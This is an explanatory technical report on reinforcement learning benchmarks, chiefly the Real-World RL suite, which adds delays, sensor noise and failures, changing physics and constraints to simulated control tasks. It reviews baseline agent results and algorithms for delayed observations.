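# Reinforcement learning test suites that add delays, noise, changing dynamics and safety constraints

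## What standard control tasks leave out, and how the RWRL suite puts it back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control something by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) that measures how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return.

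Researchers develop many reinforcement learning agents on standard tasks in which a simulated body has to balance, walk or run. These tasks are easier than controlling real machines, and a few test suites make them harder by adding delays, sensor noise, changing physics and safety limits. One of the broadest is the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite from Google Research and DeepMind. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) released it with baseline results in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*.

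The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of arriving in state sₜ₊₁ after action aₜ in state sₜ, and r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

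r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, the value in the RWRL experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Researchers usually train on this discounted sum and then report the plain return.

The Markov assumption is that the current state holds all the information needed to predict the next one, so an agent in an MDP doesn't need to remember the past. If the agent instead receives an observation that may leave part of the state hidden, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and memory becomes useful. Delays and faulty sensors cause trouble largely for this reason, because a late or broken reading is no longer enough to determine the current state.

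### The standard tasks

The RWRL suite builds on the DeepMind Control Suite (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated control tasks that runs on the physics engine MuJoCo. Researchers still use these tasks. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), for example, includes tests on 20 of them in a version for graphics processors.

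Nearly all the RWRL results come from four tasks. In cart-pole swing-up, a freely swinging pole starts out hanging down from a cart on a rail, and the agent pushes the cart to swing the pole upright and keep it there. The agent has one action and observes five numbers. The walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. It has 6 actions and earns reward for an upright torso and forward speed. The quadruped has 12 actions because each of its four legs has three actuators. The humanoid has 21 joints, 21 actions and 67 observed numbers, and its goal is to walk at one metre per second.

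Published observation sizes for the other two bodies disagree. For the walker, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list 18, which is the size of the simulator's internal state, while Tassa and colleagues list 24 observations. For the quadruped, *dm_control* (2020), which documents the software library around the Control Suite, lists 58, while the RWRL paper and the task list in *TD-MPC2* (2023) both list 78.

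The design of these tasks makes scores easy to compare. Every action component lies between −1 and 1. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so no return can exceed 1,000. According to *dm_control*, a score below 800 can safely be considered sub-optimal.

The same design removes most of what makes a physical machine hard to control. An action takes effect in the step when the agent chooses it, and the reward comes at once. Observations are current and exact, and in nearly every task a single one is enough to recover the full state. The physics stays the same from one episode to the next, and only the starting position varies. Nothing breaks, so a humanoid that falls over loses only the reward it would have earned upright. The simulation also pauses while the agent computes, and the experimenter can run as many attempts as there is computing time for.

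The developers made these choices knowingly. In the hard version of the small point-mass task, the link between controls and directions of movement changes at random every episode, so no agent without memory can solve it. Tassa and colleagues left that version out of their benchmarking set, which they wanted to be a stable, simple starting point. The wider library also has tools for corrupting sensor readings, and a worked example in *dm_control* adds random noise to a creature's joint positions. Users can do this in their own tasks, but the Control Suite tasks are meant to stay unmodified so that results remain comparable. This policy is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it means that a high score does not measure how well an agent handles delay, noise or wear.

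### From noisy pendulums to nine challenges

Tasks with noise, delays and changing dynamics existed before the Control Suite. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) assembled 31 tasks, 15 of them partially observable. These 15 are three variants each of five simple problems, such as balancing a pole or driving an underpowered car up a hill. The first variant hides all velocities, so the agent has to infer them from successive positions. The second adds Gaussian noise to the observations and delays the actions. The third changes the model's physical parameters across episodes. For these 15 tasks, Duan and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, because the agent has to combine past observations and actions to work out the current state.

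This benchmark combined noise and delay in the same variant, so nobody could tell which one caused a drop in score. Its variants also covered only the five simple problems and none of the walking bodies.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, started from the other end, with the obstacles they saw between research agents and working products, from robots and data-centre cooling to recommender systems. They named nine. In the order of the 2020 paper, these are:

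1. learning on the live system from few samples;
2. delays in actuators, sensors or rewards;
3. large state and action spaces;
4. constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, violate;
5. partial observability, which can also show up as changing or random behaviour of the system;
6. reward functions with several objectives, or with a poor specification;
7. computing each action fast enough for the system;
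8. learning offline, from fixed logs of another controller;
9. policies that operators can understand.

Delays, constraints and partial observability (which includes changing physics) are the obstacles that an experimenter can most directly add to a simulated task, and they are the focus of this report. Slow computation is treated as a kind of delay, and conflicting objectives arise when a penalty for broken constraints competes with the task's own reward. Limited samples, offline logs and explainability are different problems, which concern where an agent's data comes from and how people interpret its policy. The size of the observations matters less than one might expect. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 random numbers to the observations, the agents still reached their best performance on cart-pole, walker and quadruped, although they learned slightly more slowly on the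 walker.

The 2019 paper also described how to modify the humanoid task to present all nine challenges, using a queue of stored actions to create artificial delays. The 2020 paper supplied working code and results for every challenge except explainability, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2021. Worst-case performance became somewhat less prominent between the two papers. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester wanted agents to do well under every sampled perturbation and listed worst-case performance among their metrics, but the main figure in the 2020 results is an average.

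### How the suite works

The RWRL suite puts Control Suite tasks inside wrappers, which are pieces of code between the agent and the simulator. In the Control Suite, an agent passes an action to a function named *step*, which advances the simulation by one time step and returns a new observation and a reward. A wrapper provides the same function but alters what passes through it, so the agent's code can stay the same.

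For example, to delay actions by n steps, the wrapper places each submitted action aₜ at the back of a queue and takes from the front aₜ₋ₙ, the action the agent submitted n steps earlier. The simulator executes this older action, and the agent receives the resulting observation and reward with no indication that they belong to an earlier decision. Physical properties such as the length of a pole are not part of any message between agent and simulator, so the suite changes them in the simulated model itself, at intervals counted in episodes.

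Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count seven wrappers, although their user manual groups the settings under six headings:

| Settings | What changes | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Actions, observations or rewards arrive late | Number of time steps |
| Noise | Random error, stuck or dropped values, repeated actions | Standard deviation, or probability and duration |
| Physical perturbations | A quantity such as pole length or joint damping | Range and schedule of the changes |
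| Constraints | Limits on position, speed, force or posture | A coefficient from 1 (base level) to 0 (probably unsolvable) |
| Multiple objectives | A second reward mixed into the task's own | A mixing coefficient from 0 to 1 |
| Dimensionality | Random numbers appended to the observation | How many numbers |

The wrappers apply to eight tasks: swing-up and balance for the cart-pole, walk and run for the walker and the quadruped, and stand and walk for the humanoid. A user chooses the settings when loading a task, for instance cart-pole swing-up with safety constraints and an action delay of 20 steps. Each perturbation can be applied alone and its severity adjusted, so an experimenter can plot the score against the amount of one perturbation, which the bundled noise-and-delay variant of 2016 did not allow. Several perturbations can also run together, and the suite includes three preset combinations,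 the Easy, Medium and Hard levels of its combined challenge.

### The two agents and the test procedure

The baseline results come from two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Both were among the strongest on the Control Suite at the time, and they improve their policies in different ways.

*Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) introduced D4PG, which trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and maps each observation to a single action. The critic predicts the distribution of possible returns from a given action in a given state, where simpler methods predict only the average. It learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps at a time. The algorithm works out which small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate of the average return, and adjusts the actor's weights to move the action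 in that direction. In the original version, many copies of the actor gather experience in parallel. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues switched this off to make their experiments easier to reproduce.

The 2020 paper gives the number of consecutive steps as 51, where Barth-Maron and colleagues used 5. This may be a copying error, because the line directly above gives 51 as the number of bins in the critic's distribution. The setting is worth checking before repeating the work.

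DMPO adds the same kind of distributional critic to MPO, a method from *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018). *SkillS* (2022) describes MPO as a loop of three steps. The algorithm first trains the critic. It then uses stored experience to build an improved policy that gives more weight to actions the critic rates highly. Finally, it trains the policy network to imitate the improved policy, with a limit on how far the network may move from its previous version. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and unlike D4PG, the algorithm doesn't need the critic's slope with respect to the action.

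If two such different methods fail under the same perturbation, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. The comparison is still narrow. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left out two other popular algorithms, SAC and PPO, because they judged that thousands more runs would not justify the environmental impact. The networks they describe are also feedforward, so neither agent has the memory that Duan and colleagues considered necessary for tasks of this kind. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2020 paper, where they call their baseline a naive learner.

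Each agent trains five times on each of the four main tasks, with a different random seed each time. Each run lasts 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 30 million steps. The score is normally the mean return over the last 100 training episodes.

Agents in the suite train inside the perturbed task, which affects how to read almost every score. An agent that faces a nine-step delay has faced it since its first episode, so its score measures how well it can perform after long practice with the delay, not how well a finished controller would cope if the delay appeared suddenly. The 2020 paper tests something like the second case only for altered physics. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues defend their procedure on the ground that a real system has no separate environment for evaluation, so an agent must learn and perform in the same place. That is fair, but few physical machines would survive the 30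 million steps of practice that simulation allows.

The nominal tasks, with every perturbation off, give the yardstick. The figures are mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | D4PG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 859.6 (5.7) | 859.1 (18.1) |
| Walker walk | 983.2 (9.7) | 977.7 (14.5) |
| Quadruped walk | 998.7 (0.3) | 998.4 (3.7) |
| Humanoid walk | 934.0 (27.3) | 788.5 (33.9) |

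The D4PG column agrees well with older results. Tassa and colleagues measured D4PG scores of 845.5 on cart-pole swing-up, 982.7 on the walker and 931.4 on the humanoid after 100 million steps, so a weak implementation is unlikely to explain the results once the perturbations are on. The cart-pole score is lower than the walker's partly because the agent earns little reward until the pole is up. The quadruped score is the highest despite the task's 12 actions, and both agents learn the quadruped faster than the walker, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute to the stability of a four-legged body.

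The weakest result is DMPO's 788.5 on the humanoid, just under the 800 mark, so this agent has not fully mastered the task even in perfect conditions. Retention, the score on the perturbed task divided by the score on the nominal one, is therefore useful for comparisons across tasks. A humanoid score of 467 would be 50% retention for D4PG but 59% for DMPO.

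## Delays in acting, sensing and reward

Real machines respond late when a sensor or motor runs at a low frequency, a safety check holds up a command, or an action takes time to show its effect. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of a robot vehicle's brakes and of recommender systems, where the true reward may take weeks to become known. According to Liotet (2023) in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, simulation studies have used constant delays from one step, for driving and locomotion, up to 63 steps, for controlling fluid flow.

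### How the suite creates a delay

The queue that delays actions in the RWRL suite is an n-step buffer, and the same kind of buffer can delay observations or rewards. With an observation delay, actions take effect immediately but the agent receives each observation n steps late. With a reward delay, only the reward is late. The table shows a timeline for n = 3, where sₜ is the simulator's state at step t, aₜ is the action the agent chooses at that step, and rₜ is the reward for that step.

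| Step | Action delay | Observation delay | Reward delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Agent sees s₃ and chooses a₃; simulator executes a₀ | Agent sees s₀ and chooses a₃; simulator executes a₃ | Agent sees s₃; simulator executes a₃; agent receives r₀ |
| 4 | Agent sees s₄ and chooses a₄; simulator executes a₁ | Agent sees s₁ and chooses a₄; simulator executes a₄ | Agent sees s₄; simulator executes a₄; agent receives r₁ |
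| 5 | Agent sees s₅ and chooses a₅; simulator executes a₂ | Agent sees s₂ and chooses a₅; simulator executes a₅ | Agent sees s₅; simulator executes a₅; agent receives r₂ |

During the first three steps the buffer has nothing to release yet, so the experimenter must choose what fills the gap. Liotet uses random actions and warns that the choice can change the return. If a task rewards speed and the filler actions accelerate the machine, the delayed agent starts with the machine already moving and can outscore an agent with no delay. In the RWRL experiments the gap is at most 20 of 1,000 steps for actions and observations, which limits the effect.

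Slow computation can cause high latency and low throughput. Latency is the time an agent needs to turn one observation into an action, and the suite models it as an action delay. Throughput is the rate at which the agent can process observations. If throughput is too low, the agent has to skip some observations, which the suite models by repeating actions. The agent chooses an action at step 0, the simulator executes it for k steps, and the agent chooses again at step k. Splitting the observations among more computers can raise throughput, but each observation may still take as long to process.

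An action repeated for k steps is less stale, on average, than one delayed by k steps. With a three-step delay, every action responds to a situation three steps old. An action repeated for three steps is fresh in its first step and two steps old in its last, so its average age is one step. In general, the average age of a repeated action is (k − 1)/2 steps. For k = 20 that is 9.5 steps, less than half the age under a 20-step delay, so equal values of the two settings shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

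Repeating actions also preserves the Markov property if the agent chooses only once every k steps. The state at step 0 and the chosen action still determine the probabilities for the state at step k, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with coarser time steps. Liotet suggests repeating actions when computation takes longer than one step, because otherwise the agent would have to start choosing a new action before it had finished choosing the previous one.

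### Why a delay hides part of the state

Suppose the cart-pole task has an action delay of three steps, and the cart and pole have exactly the same positions and velocities at two different moments. At one moment the queue holds three pushes to the left, and at the other it holds three pushes to the right. The agent sees the same observation both times, but the next three steps will go differently. In symbols, the next state follows

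p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ₋₃)

and aₜ₋₃ is neither part of the observation nor the action the agent is now choosing, so the task has become a POMDP.

The remedy is to show the agent the queue. For a delay of n steps, define the augmented state

xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

which joins the current state to the n actions that are still waiting. One step later it becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (sₜ₊₁, aₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ).

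The first entry of xₜ₊₁ is sₜ₊₁, which depends only on sₜ and aₜ₋ₙ, and xₜ contains both. The entries up to aₜ₋₁ are copied from xₜ and moved forward one place, and the last entry is aₜ, the action the agent has just chosen. So xₜ and aₜ together determine the probability of every possible xₜ₊₁, which is the Markov property. The reward depends on sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ and sₜ₊₁, so it fits the new model as well. A standard algorithm can learn on the augmented state, and the best policy based on it is also the best possible policy for the delayed task, because earlier states and actions would add no useful information.

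Each step of delay adds one full action to the input. With the observation sizes in the RWRL paper, the input grows as follows.

| Task | Observation | Action | Input at n = 3 | Input at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 1 | 8 | 25 |
| Walker | 18 | 6 | 36 | 138 |
| Quadruped | 78 | 12 | 114 | 318 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 21 | 130 | 487 |

A neural network can easily accept 487 numbers, but learning what to do in so many different situations is harder. If the state and action sets are finite, there are |S| × |A|ⁿ augmented states, a number that grows exponentially with the delay. Even if each of the humanoid's 21 actions had only two settings, three waiting actions would allow 2⁶³ combinations, about nine billion billion. Much of the work on delay since then has tried to keep the augmented state's guarantee while avoiding this growth. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning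 for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still starts from the augmented state.

### When a late action equals a late observation

Under an observation delay, the newest state the agent has is sₜ₋ₙ, and the simulator has since executed aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁. The augmented state is therefore

xₜ = (sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁).

With an observation delay of n steps, as with an action delay, the agent must choose its action from the last state it has seen and the n actions whose effects it has not seen yet. The next state it sees follows the same transition probabilities in both cases. Constant action and observation delays therefore pose the same decision problem, and an agent with both must remember as many past actions as the sum of the two delays. This applies to the suite's combined challenge, which includes both.

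Liotet credits Bertsekas (1987) with reducing tasks with action delays to ordinary MDPs, and Altman and Nain (1992) with doing the same for observation delays. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) treats delays in observations, actions and costs together. It shows, separately for constant and random delays, that the delayed task reduces to an ordinary MDP that differs only in the size of its state space. The argument rests on the idea that an agent may collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, provided the cost is discounted correctly.

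Action and observation delays of equal length are also equivalent for agents without memory, such as the D4PG and DMPO baselines. Under either delay of n steps, the action that takes effect in state sₜ is the policy's response to sₜ₋ₙ, so a given policy moves the body the same way after the start-up steps. This is consistent with Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' finding that action and observation delays of equal length led to similar performance.

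The RWRL paper also gives a formula for the reward at step t under each kind of delay, and the one for observation delay looks wrong. For an action delay, the paper gives r(sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ), which is correct because the simulator executes the old action in sₜ. For an observation delay, it gives r(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ), but the simulator has already reached sₜ when it executes aₜ, so the step earns r(sₜ, aₜ). *Blind Decision Making* (2020), which deals with delayed observations, uses the same fact in a proof, where the reward depends on the environment's state and not on the state available to the agent. The RWRL formula would be right if the suite computed rewards from late observations, but the suite's manual lists reward delay as a separate setting. More likely, r(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ) describes how the learner records the reward, under the old observation and the new action.

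Observation and action delays differ in timing, since an action affects the reward immediately under an observation delay alone but n steps later under an action delay. Rewards that arrive without delay also give an agent with delayed observations some information about the current state, because the reward depends on that state before the agent can observe it, a point Liotet attributes to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. The baseline agents can't use this information when they act because their policies take only observations as input.

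### What delays cost the baseline agents

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained both agents with action and observation delays of 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 steps, and with reward delays from 10 to 100 steps. When the only problem was a delay of three steps on actions or observations, or ten steps on rewards, the agents still came close to their best performance. D4PG struggled when actions or observations were delayed by nine steps. On three of the four tasks, performance did not drop significantly until rewards were delayed by about 100 steps. On the humanoid task, it fell quickly as the reward delay grew.

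These delays are counted in steps, and the length of a step varies widely between tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the step lengths for a separate set of MuJoCo tasks. A step lasts 8 milliseconds for the two-legged walker and 50 milliseconds for the four-legged ant, so a 20-step delay is 160 milliseconds for the walker and one second for the ant. To compare a simulated delay with one measured on a real machine, a reader has to multiply the number of steps by the task's step length.

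The tolerance for three steps of delay also does not extend to every agent and benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Bouteiller, Ramstedt and colleagues, 2020) tested SAC, an actor-critic method with a bonus for randomness in the policy, under a constant action delay of one step. SAC learned when its observations included the queue, but its results were close to random when they did not. The algorithms and tasks differ from those in the RWRL experiments, so it is hard to say why D4PG and DMPO coped better, though their thirty million steps of training may have helped.

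When the noise settings are off, most of the loss after the start-up steps comes from what the agents can't remember or fail to learn. The simulated physics is then essentially deterministic, so an agent with a perfect model could calculate the present state from the last state it saw and the actions since then. Liotet notes that in a task without randomness, the best achievable return is the same with and without the delay. Google's *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (2020) presents it as a convenience that users can add a 20-step action delay without changing anything else in the experiment. But an agent without memory then lacks the queue of pending actions that would make the task Markov again.

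### Why a late reward does less harm

A late reward changes nothing about what the agent sees or when its actions take effect. If all rewards arrive n steps late, the discounted return of every policy shrinks by the same factor, since

γⁿr₀ + γⁿ⁺¹r₁ + γⁿ⁺²r₂ + … = γⁿ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The order of the policies stays the same, so the best policy does too. Finite episodes complicate this slightly, because a buffer that only withholds rewards never delivers those from the last n steps. At n = 100, the lost rewards cover a tenth of the episode, which might explain part of the measured drop.

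Delayed rewards make it harder to learn which action earned them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that the agent can still credit a reward to the right action over fairly large delays, except on complicated tasks such as the humanoid. Liotet claims only that a reward delay slows learning but hardly matters for final performance if the agent knows which step each reward belongs to, because it can then move the reward back to that step in its records. The baseline agents in the RWRL experiments do not do this, and their critics match a late reward with whatever the body is doing when it arrives.

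On most of the tasks that error is probably small. If a pole is upright now, it was probably upright 40 steps ago, and a quadruped that is walking steadily earns about the same reward at every step. But the humanoid falls easily, especially early in training, so a delayed reward for standing may arrive when it is already on the ground, which rewards the agent for lying there. D4PG's critic may also have reduced the effect of reward delays. If it does learn from sums of 51 consecutive rewards, a reward that is 40 steps late still falls within the sum. This can't be the whole explanation, because DMPO was also less sensitive to reward delays than to delays in acting or sensing.

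### Why the quadruped tolerates repetition

The repetition experiments used k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 16 and 20, where k = 1 is the ordinary task. Performance generally fell as k rose, but it fell less for the quadruped than for the cart-pole and the walker, even though the quadruped has more observations and actions than either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues again suggest stability as the explanation, and rank the quadruped as the most stable of the four bodies and the humanoid as the least.

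They did not test this separately, but the mechanics support it. For an idealised upright pole of length ℓ with its weight at the tip, a small tilt θ obeys

θ″ ≈ (g/ℓ)θ

where θ″ is the tilt's acceleration and g is gravity. The tilt multiplies by about 2.7 every √(ℓ/g) seconds, or roughly every third of a second for a one-metre pole. While an action repeats, the agent cannot correct this growth. A quadruped with its feet spread under its body does not topple from a small error in the same way, so the error is still small when the agent next gets to act. Large inputs and difficult physics are separate problems, and a coarse control rate mainly exposes the physics.

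### Algorithms built for delay

The most direct solution is to give the agent some memory. In 2013, Hester and Stone added recent history to the state for the robot vehicle with slow brakes. The recurrent policies of Duan and colleagues also received all the information in the augmented state, but the network had to learn what to keep.

Ramstedt and Pal, in *Real-time reinforcement learning* (2019), built a one-step delay into the basic model of the task. The state keeps changing while the agent computes an action, whereas in the usual model it stays fixed, and the action takes effect one step later. The agent therefore needs both the current state and its previous action, which together form the augmented state for n = 1. Their algorithm, RTAC, is an actor-critic method that takes this pair as input.

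Bouteiller and colleagues extended the approach to delays that change at random, such as those of a flying robot that communicates over WiFi. The observation includes the recent actions and the current length of each delay. Their algorithm, DCAC, also makes better use of stored experience. It replaces the queued actions in a stretch of that experience with those the current policy would choose, then learns from the result without running the simulator again. This works because queued actions can't affect the states the agent observes before they take effect. DCAC slightly outperformed SAC with the augmented observation at a constant delay of one step, where DCAC reduces to RTAC, and clearly outperformed it at a total delay of three steps.

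Another family of methods learns a model of the physics and uses it to estimate the present state from the last observation and the queue. An ordinary policy then acts on the estimate. This avoids the large augmented input, but the model must apply its predictions to each other n times, and errors accumulate. Randomness sets a limit as well. Walsh and colleagues (2009) studied tasks in which, for every state and action, one outcome has a probability of at least 1 − ε. By their bound, which Liotet reproduces, predicting the most likely state costs at most

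γεR / (1 − γ)²

in discounted return, where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, and the largest discounted return any policy can achieve is 100. Even one percent of randomness thus makes the guarantee almost empty at the discount factor of the RWRL experiments. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the theory doesn't promise it.

### The conservative agent

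Random delays cause an extra problem because observations can arrive together or out of order. Lee and colleagues address this with a simple method they call the conservative agent. If no delay can exceed m steps, the agent holds every observation until it is exactly m steps old. This makes the delay constant, so any algorithm for constant delays will work.

They combined this rule with BPQL, an algorithm that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023 for constant delays. The combined method works as follows.

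1. For the first m steps, the agent executes random or empty actions and stores whatever arrives.
2. At each later step t, it takes sₜ₋ₘ from the store, adds the m actions since then, and gives this augmented state to the policy, which chooses the next action.
3. Once the true state at the time of an earlier decision has become available, the agent records it together with the augmented state on which the policy had based that decision.
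4. The critic trains on the true states and the policy trains on the augmented ones.

The critic can use information that the policy lacks because it is only needed in training, when the late states have arrived. For a recorded step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | x′)].

Here x′ is the next augmented state, a′ is an action the policy π samples in that state, and the term with α is SAC's bonus for randomness. The benchmark's humanoid has 376 numbers per observation and 17 per action, so a delay of 20 steps gives the policy 716 inputs. The critic takes 393 inputs at any delay. The method is approximate because the value of an augmented state is not exactly the average value of the true states it might represent.

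Lee and colleagues tested six tasks with delays drawn uniformly from 1 to m, for m = 5, 10 and 20. Each agent trained for one million steps with five random seeds. The scores below are averages over the six tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1, because returns on these tasks have no common maximum. Delayed-SAC predicts the present state with a learned model. State Augmentation-MLP trains its critic on offline data in which the delays have been undone.

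| Method | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative BPQL | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| DCAC | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Delayed-SAC | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| State Augmentation-MLP | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

SAC that made no allowance for delay scored about as badly as a random policy. On the humanoid, conservative BPQL reached a return of 3,158 at m = 5, close to the 3,228 that SAC achieved without delay, but only 1,144 at m = 20. On the ant at m = 5, it scored 1.12, beating SAC without delay, so scores can exceed 1.

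Delayed-SAC beat Lee and colleagues' method on the inverted pendulum, although they write that their method did best on every task. Delayed-SAC was slightly ahead at m = 5 and m = 10, and led by 934 to 567 at m = 20. Prediction works well on the pendulum because it has only four observed numbers and one action, which makes its physics easy to model. The researchers also applied their conservative rule to VDPO, a different constant-delay algorithm. The combination did better than BPQL on the ant at all three settings, but scored only 19 on the pendulum at m = 20.

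On most tasks, conservative BPQL under random delays earned returns close to those of plain BPQL under a constant delay of m. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the version with random delays scored higher at all three settings, by 22 percent at m = 20, which the theory doesn't predict. With five seeds, this difference could be due to chance.

The conservative agent loses little by always waiting for the maximum delay, even though the average delay at m = 20 is only 10.5 steps. Lee and colleagues require the agent to use states in their original order, and in their formal model it advances by at most one state per step. An agent that has fallen behind can therefore never catch up, and its lag equals the longest delay so far. With uniform delays up to 20 steps, there is about a 95 percent chance that a full 20-step delay occurs within the first 60 states. After that, any agent under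 these rules is 20 steps behind. An agent that could skip to the newest observation would have more to gain from short delays, but these experiments do not measure how much.

The rule is also inefficient when delays are usually short but occasionally very long, because the agent always waits as long as the maximum delay. For such systems, Lee and colleagues suggest a cutoff below the maximum. If an observation arrives after the cutoff, the agent reuses the previous one. Choosing the cutoff requires knowing how the delays are distributed, which the operator of a real machine may not know.

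## Noisy sensors, failed sensors and missing information

A delayed observation is still correct, and an agent that remembers its recent actions can largely make up for the delay. A faulty sensor is harder to handle because the correct reading may never arrive. The RWRL suite can add random error to readings, freeze them, replace them with zeros or add irrelevant numbers alongside them. These faults differ in how much information they destroy and how much of it an agent with memory could recover.

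### Beliefs about a hidden state

A POMDP extends an MDP with a set X of possible observations and a function O(x | s), which gives the probability of observing x when the true state is s. When sensors are noisy, many states can produce the same observation, so the agent has to weigh them by probability.

The belief state bₜ contains these probabilities. For every state s, it gives the probability that the system is in s, given all the observations and actions so far. After an action a and a new observation x, the belief changes as follows:

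bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ O(x | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) bₜ(s)

The sum predicts how likely each new state s′ is, and the factor O(x | s′) corrects that prediction by how likely the new observation x is in that state. The symbol ∝ means the results still need to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a pole is equally likely to lean left or right, and a sensor reports the correct side 70 percent of the time. One report of "left" raises the probability of a left lean to 70 percent. If the pole stays on the same side, a second report of "left" raises it to 84 percent and a third to 93 percent. For an agent that uses only the latest report, the probability stays at 70 percent.

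Like the augmented state for delays, the belief state restores the Markov property, and the best policy based on it is optimal for the POMDP. With a constant delay, the agent only has to remember a fixed number of actions, but with noisy sensors, any past reading may still be useful. If sensors can fail, the hidden state also includes which ones are broken and how much longer they will stay broken. An exact belief usually takes too much computation for a walking robot, so practical agents approximate it with a neural network with memory.

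### What each fault destroys

| Fault | What the agent receives | What it loses | What memory can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The true value plus a random error | Precision | Much of the precision, from many readings |
| Stuck sensor | The last value before the failure | Any change since then | The fact that the value is old, and an estimate of the change |
| Dropped sensor | Zero | The current value | The last good value, and an estimate of the change |
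| Dummy inputs | All true values plus random numbers | Nothing | Nothing to recover |

The suite adds noise with the same standard deviation to every reading, regardless of the reading's scale. The cart-pole has five readings: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the velocities of the cart and the pole. The sine shows which way the pole leans, and its size is 0.17 at a lean of 10 degrees. At that lean, a single noisy reading of the sine has the correct sign 96 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 72 percent with 0.3. With 1.0, it is correct 57 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

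Averaging n independent readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so the average of 100 readings at a noise level of 1.0 is as precise as one reading at 0.1. But the pole moves between readings, so the agent has to combine them with a prediction of the pole's motion, as the belief update does.

Suppose the sine reading drops to zero while the cosine reads 0.95. Since sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, the true sine must be 0.31 or −0.31, so the agent can calculate how far the pole leans but not which way. If it stores the previous observation, it can probably infer the direction too. A stuck sensor would still show the old sine, most likely with the correct sign, but the agent cannot detect from that reading alone that it is old. Comparing two successive observations would reveal this, because a continuously changing quantity almost never repeats exactly.

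When the noise is on the actions instead, the agent still sees the true state and each random error is independent of the last, so the task remains an MDP with less predictable dynamics. Memory doesn't help, but the best achievable return may fall.

### How often a complete observation arrives

Sensor failures in the suite have a probability of starting at each step and a fixed duration. Suppose each of the walker's 18 readings fails with probability 0.05 per step and stays failed for five steps. A sensor then works for about 20 steps on average before each five-step failure, so it is down 5/25 = 20 percent of the time. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that all 18 work at once is

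0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.018

or about 18 steps in an episode of 1,000. On an average step, 3.6 readings are missing. With the 24 observations that Tassa and colleagues list for the walker, only about 0.5 percent of observations would be complete.

The exact figure depends on whether a sensor can fail again while it is already down, which the suite's manual does not specify. If it can, and each new failure restarts the five-step outage, a sensor works only when no failure has begun in the last five steps. All 18 sensors then work at once on 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent, of steps.

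According to the manual by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the suite drops each component of the observation independently. This greatly reduces the share of complete observations, which would be 80 percent if all the sensors failed together. For stuck sensors, the manual also gives a probability for each component, but it does not use the word "independently".

The next table repeats the calculation for the other bodies, using the observation sizes given in the RWRL paper. The Easy, Medium and Hard levels of the combined challenge use these three settings.

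| Failure probability and duration | Cart-pole (5 readings) | Walker (18) | Humanoid (67) | Quadruped (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 1 step | 95% | 84% | 51% | 46% |
| 0.05, 5 steps | 33% | 1.8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1, 10 steps | 3% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

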